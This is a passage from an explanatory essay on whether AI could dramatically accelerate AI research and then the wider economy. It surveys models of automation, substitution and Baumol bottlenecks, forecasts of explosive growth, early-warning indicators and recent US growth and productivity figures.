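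Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

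In the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She is right to include the condition. We would expect to see a doubled pace at the start of a runaway loop, but also from a one-off gain as AI takes over a growing share of the work. In the earlier example with λ at 0.4, ten times as much labour more than doubled the growth rate even though the loop was bound to slow down. We could tell the two apart only if progress kept accelerating after AI's share of the work had stopped rising.

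The evidence so far does not rule out either outcome. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion but are probably getting close. In a July 2026 note on a paper they co-wrote about the economics of self-improvement, two METR researchers list bottlenecks in data, computing power and experiments that could make an acceleration fade, though they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They are least sure how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is the relationship that λ and β describe.

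Better estimates would require figures that only the companies have. Chan and colleagues want to know how each company divides its research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI workers. This data could show whether thinking can replace experiments, so that researchers would not need the assumptions that Whitfill and Wu had to make. But companies have commercial reasons to keep these figures private. Anthropic removed from the public assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

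## Whether AI could restart acceleration across the whole economy

Faster AI research would not speed up the whole economy by itself. Most output comes from other work, such as building houses, growing food and caring for the sick, and AI would have to do much of that work too.

### AI workers in place of people

In his 2021 report, Davidson argued that AI could restore the feedback loop between people and ideas that the demographic transition broke. If AI systems could do any job a person can, companies could use their profits to build more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output.

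He also explains the change in terms of capital, meaning equipment and buildings. If people kept making and handing out laptops, output would rise at first, but eventually the new ones would have no users. A machine that could replace both the laptop and its user would remove that limit.

Davidson calls growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% in a year. At 30%, roughly ten times the recent rate, output would double every 2.6 years. He put the chance of developing sufficiently advanced AI in time for explosive growth by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause such growth at more than one-third. Together these give a chance of more than 10%. Elsewhere in the report he puts the chance at about 30%, which is consistent with that lower bound but much higher. Without such AI, he thought growth would most likely slow down.

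His later estimates are about AI progress, so they don't revise those figures. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, he estimated in March 2025 that an intelligence explosion would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one year, and could fit as many as ten.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same 30% threshold. They estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, and give three arguments for it.

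First, AI workers would strengthen the feedback from output to further output. By Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy, doubling research effort eventually improves technology by 0.32 doublings. Doubling equipment without adding workers raises output by only about 0.3 doublings. Together these give about 0.6, so each round of growth is smaller than the last. If companies could double their workers as well as their equipment, output would double even with the same technology. The total would then be 1.32, and growth would accelerate even though ideas get much harder to find. Scarce land or energy would prevent this only if it reduced the gain from doubling workers and equipment by about a third.

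The second argument is that growth could accelerate even without better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If that bought an AI as productive as an average American worker, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30% a year. At $150,000 per worker, it would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. The estimate covers only computing, but many jobs also require a body. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI calculation that gives growth of 30% a year if general-purpose robots cost less than $10,000 each.

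Their third argument is that rapid automation could cause a temporary surge in growth. If automation raised output tenfold in eight years, growth would average 33% a year. It could then fall back to its old rate.

All three arguments assume that AI can replace people across most or all of the economy. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even without automated research. Economists largely agree about the effects of replacement on that scale, but they disagree more about what happens while people still do part of the work.

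### What people still have to do

Computers have improved enormously without speeding up growth. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that we each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people did in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix.

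We can derive this effect from a production function with two inputs that are poor substitutes for each other. Let x be the work that AI does and z everything else, with both equal to 1 at the start. As with thinking and experiments in AI research, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one can replace the other. When σ is one-half, the formula is

1/output = s/x + (1 − s)/z

where s is the share of spending that goes to the first kind of work at the start. Suppose s is one-third. If AI does ten times as much of its kind of work, the right-hand side falls from 1 to 0.7, and output rises to 1.43. If AI does an unlimited amount, the first term disappears and output rises to 1.5. It can go no higher until z increases.

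For other values of σ below 1, unlimited x multiplies output by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I* to ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at part of the economy's work. The table shows the factor by which output would rise. They prefer a σ of 0.3.

| σ | Software (2% of output) | Half of all paid work (a third of output) | 95% of all tasks |
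|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

The figures in the middle column are small partly because the formula keeps z fixed. In practice, some people whose work AI took over would move to the remaining jobs. If all the workers and equipment from the automated third moved and were just as useful in their new roles, z would rise by half, and output would rise by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 1.19. The immediate gain would probably be smaller, because an accountant, for example, would need time to retrain as an electrician.

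Poor substitution also changes what happens when a fast sector grows alongside a slow one. In Hanson's simple sum, the fast sector eventually takes over the economy. The next table shows two sectors that each start with half of spending, one growing by 30% a year and the other by 2%, when σ is one-half.

| Year | Fast sector's share of spending | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
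| 0 | 50% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 23% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 8% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 2.2% |

The fast sector never slows down, but its products become so cheap that people spend less and less of their income on them. The same happened to farming, which once made up much of the economy. After centuries of rising productivity, it is now such a small part of rich economies that further improvements hardly affect total growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

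Aghion, Jones and Jones built this effect into a model of an economy with many tasks, in which growth depends on "what is essential but hard to improve". Davidson explains that automating a fixed set of tasks in this model boosts growth only temporarily. Growth is permanently higher only if people keep automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. If they automate everything, including research, growth can explode.

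Davidson takes the bottleneck seriously but doubts that it would last. If AI could do most mental work, a huge effort could go into automating the remaining tasks, and companies could also reorganise production to avoid them. People might still do some tasks because customers want a person, as they may with a carer. He thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

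### How quickly the remaining tasks could disappear

Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950. They found that machines' productivity at their tasks rose at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. By their account, the main gain from automating a task comes later, because the machine keeps improving. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. With a σ of 0.1, the figure is at least 57%.

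These results depend on an unusual measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far companies had automated each one at different dates. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people across private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

Their model also gives a simple rule for growth when workers' share of income is stable:

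growth of income per person = improvement at human tasks + (1/(1 − σ)) × rate at which the share of human tasks shrinks

With σ at 0.3, the multiplier is 1.43. They assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year, and their business figures imply that the share of tasks done by people has recently shrunk by about 1.7% a year. For income per person to grow by 30% a year, that share would have to shrink by roughly a fifth every year. The likelihood of explosive growth therefore depends heavily on whether AI can speed up automation about tenfold and sustain that pace.

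Jones and Tonetti ran two simulations in which automation also speeds up research. In the first, AI continues the past pattern of American business. Growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% in 2040. Income reaches a singularity before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

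If 3% of tasks are never automated, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. But in the slower simulation this makes almost no difference for 75 years, so we don't need to know whether full automation is possible to forecast growth on that path for most of this century.

The slower simulation is also close to an explosion. Its growth rate approaches 19% a year, but very slowly. If the feedback were only about 5% stronger, the growth rate would have no limit, and if it were about 5% weaker, the long-run rate would be 9%. The near-term forecast is much less sensitive to the feedback's strength, because growth changes so slowly in either case.

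*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation could come sooner than Jones considers possible. Past automation cannot settle this disagreement, because earlier machines each took over a narrow set of tasks, whereas a general AI worker could take over many at once. No such worker yet operates in most of the economy.

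### Looking for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for evidence that rapid progress in computing was about to cause explosive growth. In his model, information technology keeps improving and machines can replace labour fairly easily (σ between capital and labour is above 1). As machines replace workers, capital's share of income rises and growth speeds up.

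In this model, the early signs of a singularity include faster productivity growth, a larger share of income going to capital, a larger share of information technology in the capital stock, and a capital stock that grows faster than output. Nordhaus checked American data for these and other signs and concluded that a singularity was not near. Davidson counts seven tests and reports that five pointed away from explosive growth, while the other two were moving towards it so slowly that a simple extrapolation put it at around 2100.

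Those data ended in about 2014, before modern AI. The tests could also miss another route to explosive growth. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growth can become explosive even if labour and capital are poor substitutes at any given level of automation, because companies collect more data and use it to automate more tasks. Poor substitution today is therefore weak evidence about a much more automated economy.

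Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates Nordhaus's search, keeping three of his indicators and adding nine. It drops the ratio of capital to output, because that ratio could eventually fall if each machine produced far more. In July 2026 the researchers found no decisive evidence of a transformation.

| Evidence for explosive growth | Indicators |
|---|---|
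| Strong | Capital's share of income; share of software and research in business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information technology's share of equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, output per hour and energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price ultimately goes to capital |

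Interest rates are on the list because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

The two strong results are weaker evidence than they sound. Both indicators were already rising before 2019, and the researchers deliberately count the continuation of an old trend as evidence. They also label an indicator mild or strong if it is above the 80th percentile of its expected range. Two or three of twelve unrelated indicators would pass that threshold by chance. Six did, but several of them measure much the same thing.

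The pattern fits heavy investment in AI that has not yet raised growth. We would expect it both shortly before an acceleration and during an investment boom that later disappoints. Davidson took Nordhaus's results as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but not as evidence about the second half of the century.

### Regulation, energy and organisations

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine arguments against explosive growth and find none of them decisive. They think restrictions on AI could prevent it, but probably only if governments cooperated worldwide for a long time and could control many separate developers. That would be difficult because the rewards for using AI would be very large and training it keeps getting cheaper. Davidson adds that a single country willing to remove the obstacles might be enough for explosive growth.

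They are more critical of arguments from physical limits, because people who make them rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow. Even if world output could never exceed a thousand times its present level, it could grow 30% a year for 26 years. 80,000 Hours cites Forethought's estimate that 5% of solar energy could run 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body.

A limit on how fast energy supply can expand is a stronger objection. If power plants and grids can grow by only 5% a year, and nothing else can easily replace energy, output can't grow much faster than that for long without large gains in efficiency. The formula for two poor substitutes applies here too, with energy as the slow input. Slow growth in minerals, factories or physical experiments would limit output in the same way. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such inputs are a good reason not to be confident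 in explosive growth.

Davidson replies that fast growth is physically possible. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, people already run businesses that grow by 30% a year, and some populations of plankton can double in a day. None of these is very close to the case of AI speeding up growth across the whole economy. China was catching up with technology that existed elsewhere, a business can hire from the rest of the economy, and plankton can multiply without building infrastructure such as power stations.

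Organisations may change more slowly than any of these inputs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system, for example, still has to change its procedures, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Davidson cites similar work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who suggests that the economic effects of a technology can lag decades behind its best versions.

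80,000 Hours expects AI to spread faster than earlier technologies because a digital worker could take over an existing job without much reorganisation. New companies could also build their procedures around AI from the start. This argument is strongest for jobs done entirely on a computer. It is weaker for jobs that require a licence, a building or a patient's consent, which are also likely to be among the last that AI takes over.

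### The latest figures

American growth has been strong recently but uneven. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). One good quarter means little, because growth can change quickly. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 but only 0.2% in the fourth. The estimate for the current quarter is 2.9% (Chinn, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP*, 2026).

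Productivity is a better guide to AI's effect. Output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous twelve years but about the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. That is far below the 4% to 6% that growth should have reached by now in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947, which is consistent with the rising capital share in the Stanford indicators.

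Estimates of AI's contribution to growth vary widely. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* quotes the economist Jason Furman's estimate that data centres and related spending accounted for roughly 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Naroff (2026), in *AI will drive the economy in 2026, for better or worse*, puts the share for the same period at about a quarter. Imports may explain part of the gap. When a company buys foreign chips, statisticians count them as investment and then subtract them as imports, so an estimate that leaves out the subtraction will be higher.

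Both figures measure spending on AI, not what AI produces. A new data centre adds to output while it is being built, even if nobody uses it afterwards. For a feedback loop, AI also has to make the rest of the economy more productive, and there is less evidence that it does. An economist at Capital Economics, in a note quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that AI is contributing a lot to productivity growth, because output in information and communication industries had risen while employment fell. But his evidence covers only one part of the economy, and some of the earlier job cuts probably followed overhiring during the pandemic.

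Forecasts for the next decade are mostly modest. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.7 points. Even the higher estimate would raise American productivity growth only from about 2.3% a year to 3%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) predicts similarly modest effects, based on Charles Jones's work.

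Economists' longer forecasts are also cautious, though they often leave out the possibility of explosive growth from advanced AI. In a survey that Davidson describes, every expert gave a 90% chance that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The average forecast was 2.1%. But the organisers showed the experts growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not ask about advanced AI or explosive growth. The experts also did not specialise in such long forecasts.

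AI companies are investing as if they expect much more. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and may spend about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate what would justify such spending. In their model, a productivity boom makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive, and they assume a 50% chance of such a boom in each of two years. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that average growth in the model then rises from 2% to 7% a year. This is far above most economists' forecasts but well short of 30%. The estimate is inferred from what companies spend, and they could be wrong about the returns.
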